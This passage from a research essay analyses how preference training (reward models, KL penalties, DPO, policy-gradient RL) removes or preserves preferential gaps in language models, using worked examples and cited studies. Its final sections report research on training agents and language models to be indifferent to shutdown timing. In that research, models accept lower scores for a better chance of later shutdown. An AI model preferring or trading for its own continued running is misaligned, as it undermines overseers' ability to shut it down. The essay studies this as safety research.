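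| A gap, with unranked pairs going to the first option | First option | First option |
| A gap, with unranked pairs going to the album | Album in both orders | Album in both orders |
| A preference for the album worth more than a dollar | Album in both orders | Album in both orders |

The second row is the most informative. Swapping the order of the options should not matter, but it reverses the answer, while a one-dollar improvement that otherwise affects the model's choices does not decide it. A complete ranking could still produce this pattern if the model gives the dollar less weight in the harder comparison, so that the advantage of coming first outweighs it.

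The test cannot distinguish between the last two rows. A researcher could reword the options, for example by calling the album "a book of wedding photographs", to check whether the model just favors a particular word. If the album still wins, the probability the model assigns to it may help. A model that gives the album 52% and names it only because of greedy decoding will name it about half the time at a temperature of 1. A model that gives it 99.9% will still name it almost every time, and the researcher can't tell from its answers alone whether a preference or an arbitrary rule produced that figure.

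## How training on preference comparisons removes or keeps gaps

Preference optimisation can make a model pick one option almost every time, even when the people who supplied the comparisons split evenly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A preferential gap can disappear at either stage of training.

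### How a reward model invents a preference

Suppose raters compare three pairs equally often. They split evenly between the egg and the album, and between the egg with a dollar and the album, but they choose the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each option a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce all three figures, so the model can only fit them as closely as possible.

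In the best fit, the scores predict as many wins for each option as it actually had. The egg with the dollar wins 0.50 of its comparisons with the album and 0.95 of those with the plain egg, a total of 1.45. The figures are symmetrical, so if the album scores 0 and the egg with the dollar scores s, the plain egg scores −s. The value of s must satisfy

1 / (1 + e^−s) + 1 / (1 + e^−2s) = 1.45,

which gives s ≈ 0.66. The reward model therefore predicts that the egg with the dollar beats the album 66% of the time and that the album beats the plain egg 66% of the time. Neither preference is in the data. It also predicts that the egg with the dollar beats the plain egg only 79% of the time, so it understates the one preference the raters did have.

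Real comparison data may rarely pair an option with a slightly improved copy of itself. Suppose the two pairs that include the album each appear ten times as often as the pair of eggs. The best-fitting scores are then 0.15 for the egg with the dollar, 0 for the album and −0.15 for the egg alone, and the egg with the dollar beats the album in only 54% of predicted choices. This weakens the invented preference but doesn't change the ranking.

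### What the penalty for change does

A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the highest-scoring output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split raters 51 to 49. A reward model that captures this split exactly gives the first answer a slightly higher score, so the trained model never gives the second.

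Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. Training maximises

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability),

where both averages are over the new model's outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total, so the reward minus β ln(new/old) must be the same for every output. Rearranging this gives

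new probability of X ∝ old probability of X × e^(r(X)/β),

where r(X) is the reward. Training thus multiplies the odds between two outputs by e raised to the difference in their rewards divided by β. The table applies this to a model that had copied the raters' choices perfectly, using the scores 0.66, 0 and −0.66.

| β | Egg over album | Egg and a dollar over album | Egg and a dollar over egg |
|---|---|---|---|
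| Before training | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 48% | 52% | 96% |
| 1 | 34% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A β of 10 leaves the gap nearly intact. At 1, the model still lacks a preference between the album and either egg, but adding the dollar makes it choose the egg over the album 32 percentage points more often, whereas it didn't change how often the raters did. At 0.1, the model ranks the egg with the dollar first, the album second and the plain egg last. If choosing an option 95% of the time counts as preferring it, the gap closes once β falls below about 0.23.

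*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even with the smaller scores of 0.15, 0 and −0.15, the model would then choose the egg with the dollar over the album 82% of the time at β = 0.1, and almost 100% of the time at β = 0.01. But the formula assumes that training continues until it reaches the best solution. Developers can stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to its old odds, although Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the target.

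The same arithmetic exaggerates majorities. Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share p of raters prefers one of two outputs, training makes that output's probability proportional to its old probability times p^(1/β). If the two outputs were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, an output that 80% of raters prefer ends up with a probability of 99.9999%.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the aim of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second account, since removing the penalty makes the collapse complete and increasing it brings back the old model's odds. Slocum and colleagues are still right to object that a single number, β, controls both how varied the outputs are and how closely they follow the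 old model.

### When the reward model sees both options

The scores of 0.66, 0 and −0.66 depend on the reward model scoring each egg the same way whatever the alternative is. But the prompt is also an input to the reward model, so if the prompt names both options, the scores can change with the comparison, as a language model's logits do. If the reward model gives the album the same score as whichever egg it is compared with, training leaves the original odds unchanged at any value of β, and the gap remains.

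The scores would have to be almost exactly equal. If raters are evenly split but the data contain only 100 comparisons of a pair, chance alone will often produce a split of 55 to 45. With β at 0.1, training turns that into an 88 to 12 split in the model's choices. To keep the trained model choosing each option between 45% and 55% of the time, the estimated split must be within half a percentage point of even. Getting the typical error that small takes about 10,000 comparisons of that one pair.

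Equal scores also cannot restore a gap the model has already lost. If the album had a probability of 99% after earlier training, it stays at 99%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are equal and the KL penalty is weak, the best solution tends to concentrate on a few outputs under either of the two common forms of the penalty.

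Xiao and colleagues treat the old model's influence as a bias because it stops the trained model from matching the raters' preferences. But the same influence also preserves gaps that the old model learned by imitation, so whether the influence helps depends on how well the old model copied people.

### What happens to ties

Raters who cannot choose between two outputs may be able to say so, but developers often discard these judgments. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, which makes close pairs unlikely.

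Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO has the same best solution as the penalised training above, with the change in an output's probability serving as its reward. If the developer drops every tie between the album and the eggs, the data no longer include any comparison of the two, so the model's choice between them depends on what it learned from other pairs.

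Chen and colleagues tested how a translation model trained with DPO treats tied pairs. They had the model produce 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. After DPO on clear pairs alone, the model's implied preference probabilities for new tied pairs were overwhelmingly close to 0 or 1. It separated translations of similar quality as sharply as it separated good ones from bad ones.

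Including the tied pairs, with the slightly better translation marked as the winner, brought these probabilities closer to 50%. It also kept the model closer to its starting point, as the theory predicts, but translation quality fell. A developer who cares only about quality therefore has a reason to drop ties.

Another option is to count each tie as half a win for each side. If raters call the album tied with both eggs, this produces the same even splits as before, and a reward model with one score per option again assigns scores of 0.66, 0 and −0.66.

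Chen and colleagues changed DPO to predict ties, using two older statistical models. In the Rao–Kupper model, raters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie depends on the two options' chances of winning. Both versions translated as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model. With β at 0.1, the Rao–Kupper version correctly identified 72% of new tied pairs, compared with 33% for DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

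These methods allow for ties, but they can't fully distinguish a gap from indifference, because the chance of a tie depends only on the difference between two scores. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good options tie half the time. Suppose the egg with the dollar beats the plain egg 95% of the time and the album scores halfway between them. Both models then predict that the egg with the dollar ties with the album in about 24% of comparisons and beats it in more than 70%.

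A developer could set the threshold high enough that the album ties with both eggs, but low enough that the egg with the dollar still beats the plain one. This works only for narrow gaps. Suppose raters reliably notice one extra dollar, so each dollar adds more than the threshold to the egg's score. The egg with two dollars then scores more than two thresholds above the plain egg, so the album cannot be within one threshold of both. The model has to predict a preference between the album and at least one of those eggs.

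Human gaps can be much wider than that. Messerli and Reuter's averages suggested a gap of about 18 holidays between careers in law and architecture. A threshold model could fit this gap only if people failed to notice up to nine extra holidays when comparing two otherwise identical jobs.

Training would keep a wide gap only if the data included ties and sweetened pairs and the model judged the two options together instead of scoring each one separately. Slocum and colleagues mention methods that do not assume a consistent ranking and that, under some conditions, represent preferences in proportion to how common they are. These methods are harder to use because they require several agents to train against one another.

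### How familiar wording breaks ties

Raters may also favour one of two equally good outputs for a reason unrelated to its content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

reward = true value + α × ln(old probability) + noise,

using the probability that a model trained only on imitation gives a text as a measure of how typical it is.

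The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model measured typicality. Some of this may be a real preference rather than a bias, because the pairs were matched only on correctness and typical wording may also be clearer.

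Typicality bias matters for gaps because it can break even an exact tie. Training without the bias leaves the odds between two equally valued outputs unchanged, but the bias raises those odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so a split of 60 to 40 becomes 94 to 6, and a split of 52 to 48 becomes 63 to 37. These figures are only illustrative, since Zhang and colleagues estimated α from long answers rather than one-word choices, but the direction of the effect is clear. A model that leaned slightly towards the album after imitation would lean further towards it, even if every rater thought the two options equally good.

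### How much variety models lose

Researchers usually measure this loss as mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that an early study by Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change diversity on an instruction-following test. Later work has tried to identify which stage of training causes the loss.

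In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the model's diversity before post-training.

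| Stage | Model that reasons before answering | Model that answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% |

In both models, fine-tuning on examples removed more diversity than DPO did. The examples for the reasoning model came from only two other language models, while those for the direct model came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matter as well as the method. DPO may have removed little diversity from the reasoning model because little remained. Turning off the reasoning did not restore the diversity.

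In other results, diversity is lost later, during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found that fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity, while direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After DPO, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers had the same meaning. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the effect of fine-tuning depends on how varied the examples are.

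Less varied text does not necessarily mean fewer gaps. A model could describe the egg in the same words every time and still choose it over the album half the time. In PRISM, a set of conversations on contested topics, the reasoning model's answers lost 78% of their diversity but still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model retained several points of view or was just incoherent. Losing some variety is good, because training removes wrong answers. Researchers would have to measure choice probabilities before and after preference optimisation to find out whether it removes gaps.

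### Training that keeps a distribution

Several methods try to make the trained model's probabilities match preferences instead of exaggerating them. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied outputs, chosen so that the odds between two outputs match those implied by the reward model. Applying the bonus to all outputs made a small model produce nonsense, so they limited it to outputs that were plausible under the original model. The average distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

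Matching the reward model avoids magnifying its errors but still copies them, so it is not enough to keep a gap. With scores of 0.66, 0 and −0.66, this method would choose the egg with the dollar over the album 66% of the time, although the raters split evenly. It would also choose the plain egg over the egg with the dollar 21% of the time, while the raters did so 5% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning splits the penalty into two parts, so a developer can control variety separately from closeness to the old model. At one setting, the trained model produces two outputs in proportion to the shares of raters who prefer each, apart from the old model's influence. In tests with Mistral-7B, the method produced more varied answers than DPO at similar quality, solved more hard math problems when given many attempts, and gave better-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice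 questions.

The best results came from settings between standard DPO and full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise may be one reason. Raters in the dataset they used disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Exaggerating the majority preference helps filter out that error, but it would also erase any real gaps.

Other remedies change the training objective for cases where several outputs earn high rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues define a target that covers many such outputs, while *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) compares groups of outputs with a target distribution during training for reasoning tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads the model to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. All three could keep a model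 choosing both of two equally rewarded options, but none would correct a reward model that ranks the album between the two eggs.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues change the prompt rather than the model, asking for several answers with a probability for each. This made creative writing outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The paper also reports a test closer to human choice, in which models played people asked to donate to a charity. The amounts they gave were closer to the real distribution when the models listed several possible replies than when they gave only one.

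The probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for all possible answers worked about as well. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities, while Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities. A model that lists the egg and the album at 50% each may still name the album every time it has to choose.

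Further training on human answers may be the most direct remedy. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chatbots on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers agree by the chance that two people from the same demographic group agree. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

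Small datasets sometimes moved models further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering. In a separate experiment on computer programs, two models began with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions are close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the right amount of variety.

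This measure would be too coarse for a sweetening test. If people split evenly between the album and the egg with a dollar, two of them agree half the time. A model that chooses the egg with a dollar 65% of the time agrees with itself 54.5% of the time. That is 1.09 times the human level, so it falls within 10%, and the ratio would be the same if the model favoured the album instead. A model could therefore have an acceptable amount of variety and still respond strongly to a dollar that made no difference to people.

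Chen, Slocum, Skobelev and their colleagues tested their methods on translations, summaries, chat, mathematics, surveys and code, but not on sweetened pairs. Such a test would need few resources. A researcher could train copies of one model on the same comparisons with different values of β, with and without ties, and measure each copy's probabilities on the sweetening test.

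## Whether training for goals pushes out inherited gaps

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as fixing a bug or running a simulated business. The score often depends on the outcome of many separate choices. A model that lacks a preference in several of those choices could end up with something worse than it started with. This possibility is the basis of the best-known argument that capable agents will not keep preferential gaps.

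### The money-pump argument

An agent that cannot rank the album against the egg, with or without an extra dollar, may trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The egg alone is what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a souring of the egg with the dollar, meaning that it is the same except that it is certainly worse in some way the agent cares about.

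An agent indifferent between the album and the egg with the dollar would prefer the album to the plain egg, so it would refuse the second trade. An agent with a gap can also refuse, since its preferences allow both trades but require neither.

Refusing every trade between unranked options avoids losing the dollar, but John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it can also make an agent miss a gain. Their agent trades only for things it prefers, so it never swaps the plain egg for the album, or the album for the egg with the dollar, although the two swaps together would gain it a dollar.

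Their solution is for the agent to commit in advance to accepting some of these trades. Suppose it starts with each of the three items a third of the time and then gets one offer: the album if it has the plain egg, or the egg with the dollar if it has the album. If it accepts 60% of these offers, it trades the plain egg for the album in 20% of all cases, and the album for the egg with the dollar in another 20%. It ends up with the album as often as before, but its chance of having the plain egg falls from 33% to 13%, and its chance of having the egg with the dollar rises from 33% to 53%. By its original preferences, this is an improvement. An agent that always accepted both offers would be acting on a complete ranking, with the egg with the dollar first, the album second and the plain egg last.

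Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this one tend towards complete preferences. They suggest that a designer could work out the commitment for the agent, or that stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, could do so. They acknowledge some difficulties, including that the right commitment depends on which offers the agent expects.

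### A rule that takes the past into account

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument covers only one decision rule, under which the agent judges each trade separately and refuses any that leaves it worse off by any of its standards. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he proposes a different rule, that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that trades the egg and the dollar for the album must then refuse the egg alone. It ends up with either the album or the egg and the dollar, and it likes neither less than what it started with.

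Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent in the paper compares whole plans, rules out any plan that another available plan beats, and picks freely among the rest. If it has the plain egg and knows that both offers are coming, it rules out keeping the plain egg, because trading twice would gain it a dollar. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are not circular, but it allows gaps.

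Following such a rule can make an agent act as if some gaps had closed. Petersen calls this trammelling. Once the agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, it always chooses the album over the plain egg. Without that earlier choice, it might choose either. So under the behavioural definition, whether the agent has a preference depends on what it has already turned down.

Petersen argues that this is harmless when the agent knows which choices are coming. A mule that cannot rank hay and water may walk towards either. Anyone who sees it walking can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. Petersen also proves limits on trammelling for an agent that does not foresee all its choices. If later choices involve only options the agent already knew about, it remains free to choose any option it could have picked at the start. If new options appear, some gaps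 can close, but not those between options that no other option beats.

Petersen also gives a minimum number of options that stay unranked. This result assumes that options fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. At least one option from each class then stays unranked against the others. The minimum doesn't apply to most human gaps, because a large enough improvement closes them. If adding a million dollars to the egg would make someone choose it over the album, eggs and albums are not separate classes. The result about unbeaten options still applies to these gaps.

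A commenter on Petersen's post objects that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. A single long run would show a consistent ranking, but an observer who restarted the agent many times would see it pick different plans. Restarting is therefore the better way to look for an inherited gap, though a person who relies on one long-running assistant will see only the ranking.

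An imitator will not follow such a rule unless the people in its data did or it learns to in later training. The rule also requires a record of what the agent has turned down, which a chatbot lacks if it gets the second offer in a new conversation.

### How rewards change an unranked choice

*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them. Petersen's proof answers the first claim. An agent could avoid every sure loss without completing its preferences, but training might still close the gaps.

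Suppose a model chooses the album over the egg with probability p. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, adjust the log-odds of the album, ln(p / (1 − p)), after each choice. The adjustment is

- η(R − b)(1 − p) if the model chose the album, and
- −η(R − b)p if it chose the egg,

where R is the reward, η sets the size of the steps, and b is a baseline that the program subtracts from the reward. If both options always earn the same reward and the baseline does not depend on the choice, the average adjustment is

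p × η(R − b)(1 − p) − (1 − p) × η(R − b)p = 0.

On average, then, training doesn't favour either option, but the individual adjustments can add up by chance. With a reward of 1, no baseline, a step size of 0.1 and an even split, choosing the album raises its log-odds by 0.05, which makes the model slightly more likely to choose it next time. Choosing the egg does the opposite. After 400 choices, a typical drift (one standard deviation) turns the even split into about 70 to 30 in favour of one option. With more training, the model can drift into choosing one option almost every time, and it then moves back only slowly.

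A baseline equal to the reward prevents this drift, because R − b is then zero after every choice. Developers can approximate such a baseline by comparing several attempts at the same task. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), for example, a model makes four attempts to run a simulated business from the same starting point. If all four beat a reference profit, or none does, those attempts have no effect on the model.

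Some drift remains if luck affects the reward. If each option earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a baseline of 0.5 halves the size of the adjustments but doesn't remove them. After 400 choices, the split has typically drifted to about 62 to 38.

Developers can also reward a model for keeping its choices varied, usually with an entropy bonus. This bonus counteracts the drift by pulling the log-odds towards zero. But it pulls every choice towards an even split, including one that people make 70 to 30. It also weakens the model's preference for the egg with the dollar over the plain egg, unless choosing the dollar adds enough reward to offset this.

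When the dollar does earn reward, training teaches the model to respond to it. Suppose the album and the plain egg each earn 1, and the egg with the dollar earns 1.1. Each choice between the album and the egg with the dollar raises the log-odds of picking the egg by an average of η × 0.1 × p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of picking the egg. With a step size of η = 0.1, that probability rises from 50% to 95% after about 2,500 such choices. If the reward depends only on which item the model ends up with, no set of rewards that favors the dollar can preserve the gap, for the same reason that no single scale of scores can represent a gap.

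Training can also close gaps when it penalises only the loss in the money pump. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and the dollar and earns a reward of 1 unless it ends up with the plain egg. If it makes the first swap with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, its average reward is 1 − p₁p₂. To avoid the loss, it only needs to stop making the second swap, as Thornley's rule requires. But a policy gradient lowers the log-odds of the first swap in proportion to p₁p₂(1 − p₁) and those of the second in proportion to p₁p₂(1 − p₂). If both probabilities start at 50%, they stay equal as they fall. By the time the agent loses the dollar in 1% of runs, down from 25%, it makes each swap 10% of the times it is offered.

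The agent now usually keeps the egg and the dollar when offered the album, and keeps the album when offered the plain egg. This is close to the complete ranking in Wentworth and Lorell's argument. So they could be right about where training leads, even though Petersen is right that an agent can avoid losses without a complete ranking. The result depends on where the agent starts. If it had learned from people to make the second swap only rarely, training would do less to discourage the first.

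These calculations treat each choice separately, but in a real network all choices depend on the same parameters. Training on software tasks could therefore change how a model chooses between an egg and an album, in a direction the formulas do not predict.

### Whether more capable models choose more consistently

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models chose between pairs of tasks and then started work on the ones they chose. Each model chose one question to answer from each of 900 pairs and, in a separate experiment, one piece of professional work from each of 720 pairs. More capable models were less likely to choose in cycles between questions (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences in both experiments (correlations of 0.51 and 0.55). Mazeika and colleagues reported the same two trends in their 2025 study of utility engineering,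 but that study only asked models which outcome they preferred and did not have them act on it.

Some of the trend may come from position bias. A model that tends to pick whichever task comes first will produce cycles when the order is random. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for cycles was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional work, which could easily be chance. They consider the full results more representative, because a model that chooses in cycles is incoherent whatever the reason. But the reason matters for preferential gaps, because a model can become more consistent by losing a position bias without closing any gaps.

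The trend also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is responsible. More capable models may be larger and have different training data, and the study didn't include any models from before post-training. It did find some strong preferences that developers probably didn't intend. Some questions were designed to elicit the kind of text a model writes when it is free to write anything, and nearly every model preferred these to every category of real users' questions. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether any person would rank the questions this way.

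*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found less consistency. The researchers asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the models' probabilities directly and tested each set in three ways.

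| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | The act ranked worse gets at least 50% in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | The act ranked worse gets at least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | Some mixture of complete rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

If the majority choice in each pair had been random, only 0.24% of sets would have passed the first test, so the models' choices had considerable structure. But 28 sets passed the first test and failed the second. If having a preference means choosing the same act at least 90% of the time, each of those sets must include at least one pair in which the model lacked a preference.

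Reversing the order of the acts also changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking. But for three of these (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok), the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, passed the strictest single-ranking test in half of its sets. All the models answered without reasoning first, so the study can't show whether training them to reason would have made them more consistent.

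### Whether forced choices can detect a gap

Wasson and colleagues' tests would not distinguish a preferential gap from a complete ranking in which some options are nearly tied. Suppose a model chooses the egg with the dollar over the album 50% of the time, the album over the plain egg 50%, and the egg with the dollar over the plain egg 95%. The model passes the first test because ranking the egg with the dollar first, the album second and the plain egg third matches at least 50% of its choices in every pair.

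The model also passes the mixture test. With three options, that test requires P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) to lie between 0 and 1, however the options are labelled X, Y and Z. Here the lowest value is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the highest is 0.95. The model fails only the test for a firmly followed ranking, and a model with a complete ranking and one close call between options would fail that test too.

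Counting cycles in single sampled choices is more informative. With the same three probabilities, the model's choices form a cycle 25% of the time. If the model were indifferent between the album and the plain egg, and chose the egg with the dollar over either of them 95% of the time, its choices would form a cycle only about 5% of the time. But a researcher can use this difference only if one option is a slightly improved copy of another. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wasson and colleagues compared such a copy with a third, different option.

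Some theorists hold that choices cannot reveal gaps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) mentions a contrast between psychological preferences, which can naturally be incomplete, and revealed preferences, which cannot. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness.

This is right about a single forced choice. But under the behavioural definition, forced choices can reveal a gap if the researcher repeats each question, includes a sweetened option and analyses each order separately.

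In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, many models tended to choose the shorter of two versions of the same tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically. Shortening a task could therefore serve as a sweetener. A researcher could have a model choose between sorting 80 words and writing ten metaphors, then shorten the list to 70 words. If the model still splits its choices between sorting and metaphors, but reliably chooses sorting 70 words over sorting 80, it has a gap.

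### Training a model to have a gap

Reinforcement learning can also create gaps. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) wanted agents that would not resist shutdown. They proposed training an agent to lack a preference between shutting down sooner and later, while still preferring to do better within any given running time.

They trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to eight, which gives it time to reach a more valuable coin. The agent does many runs in a series, and its reward for a coin is

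λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. N is how often it has already chosen that length in the series, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of lengths available. They set λ to 0.9.

Suppose the agent is on its fifth run and has chosen the long version three times and the short one once. The program multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses the long version again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to choose between the two lengths at random with equal probability, and to collect as much as possible in either case.

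Ten agents trained with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. On a scale of randomness from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split), the agents with the new reward averaged 0.9945 and those with the ordinary reward averaged 0.199, which corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time. The agents with the new reward performed only slightly less well, collecting 90% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% under the ordinary reward.

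Dividing by m makes the two lengths equally rewarding, but a developer may not know the right number to divide by. In a further experiment, Thornley and colleagues left this step out and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Randomness stayed above 0.5 for every value between 0.1 and 10, so the agents still chose each length at least 11% of the time. This resembles a gap that survives a large improvement. However, they trained new agents for each value, so they didn't test how an agent that already had a gap would respond to an improvement.

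Cullen and colleagues applied the method to language models, then reran the experiments in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. In most of the training prompts, the model chose when it would be shut down and whether to produce stronger or weaker work. In one example, the work would score 5 or 3 with an early shutdown and 9 or 7 with a late one. The table shows how randomly the models chose between shutdown times on new tasks.

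| Model | Before this training | After ordinary reward | After reward that discourages repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

Cullen and colleagues estimated these figures from eight answers per prompt, a method by which a chooser equally likely to pick each option would average only about 0.90. The models in the last column nearly always chose the stronger work for whichever shutdown time they picked, so they were not just choosing at random. Most of the randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order.

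The ordinary reward made all four models less random, which is direct evidence that training on task scores can remove variation in a model's choices. But this reward favoured the later shutdown, which usually allowed a higher score, so the result does not show what happens when two options earn the same score. It is also unclear whether the original variation came from human indecision.

The trained gap carried over only partly to a different kind of choice. In one test, the models could accept lower scores at both shutdown times in exchange for a better chance of shutting down later. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down should refuse. Qwen3-14B accepted 87.0% of the time after training with the ordinary reward and 67.7% after training with the reward used to train the gap. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points across the four models, and 17 to 27 points when accepting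 would raise the expected score only slightly. Raising the original Qwen model's temperature to 1.6 changed its acceptance rate by at most about two points, so extra randomness alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this kind of training makes agents less useful. An agent that chooses its running time at random gives up whatever it could have gained in a longer run, and there is no limit to how large this loss can be. The published performance scores leave this loss out, because they compare an agent only with the best it could have done in the length it chose. If this is right, these gaps also might not last, because a developer who later trained the agent to maximise its total score would be rewarding the longer run, which would push the gap out again.

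### Engineered and inherited gaps

These experiments show that networks can learn through reinforcement learning to choose at random between some options and reliably between others, and still do their tasks well. This answers the objection that such a pattern is unnatural for a capable system. But the developers chose where the gap would be, and the reward kept pushing the models towards an even split. Ordinary task training has no similar reward to preserve a gap that a model has copied from people.

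The engineered gap also differs from human gaps. It is meant to apply to every pair of shutdown times, however much better the work is at one of them. A human gap disappears once one option improves enough, and within the gap people may choose one option 70% of the time rather than choosing both equally often.

A developer who wanted to preserve an inherited gap could instead reward the model for matching human choice frequencies, using the method of Arabi and colleagues. The targets would have to cover improvements of several sizes, so that the model also learned where the gap ends.
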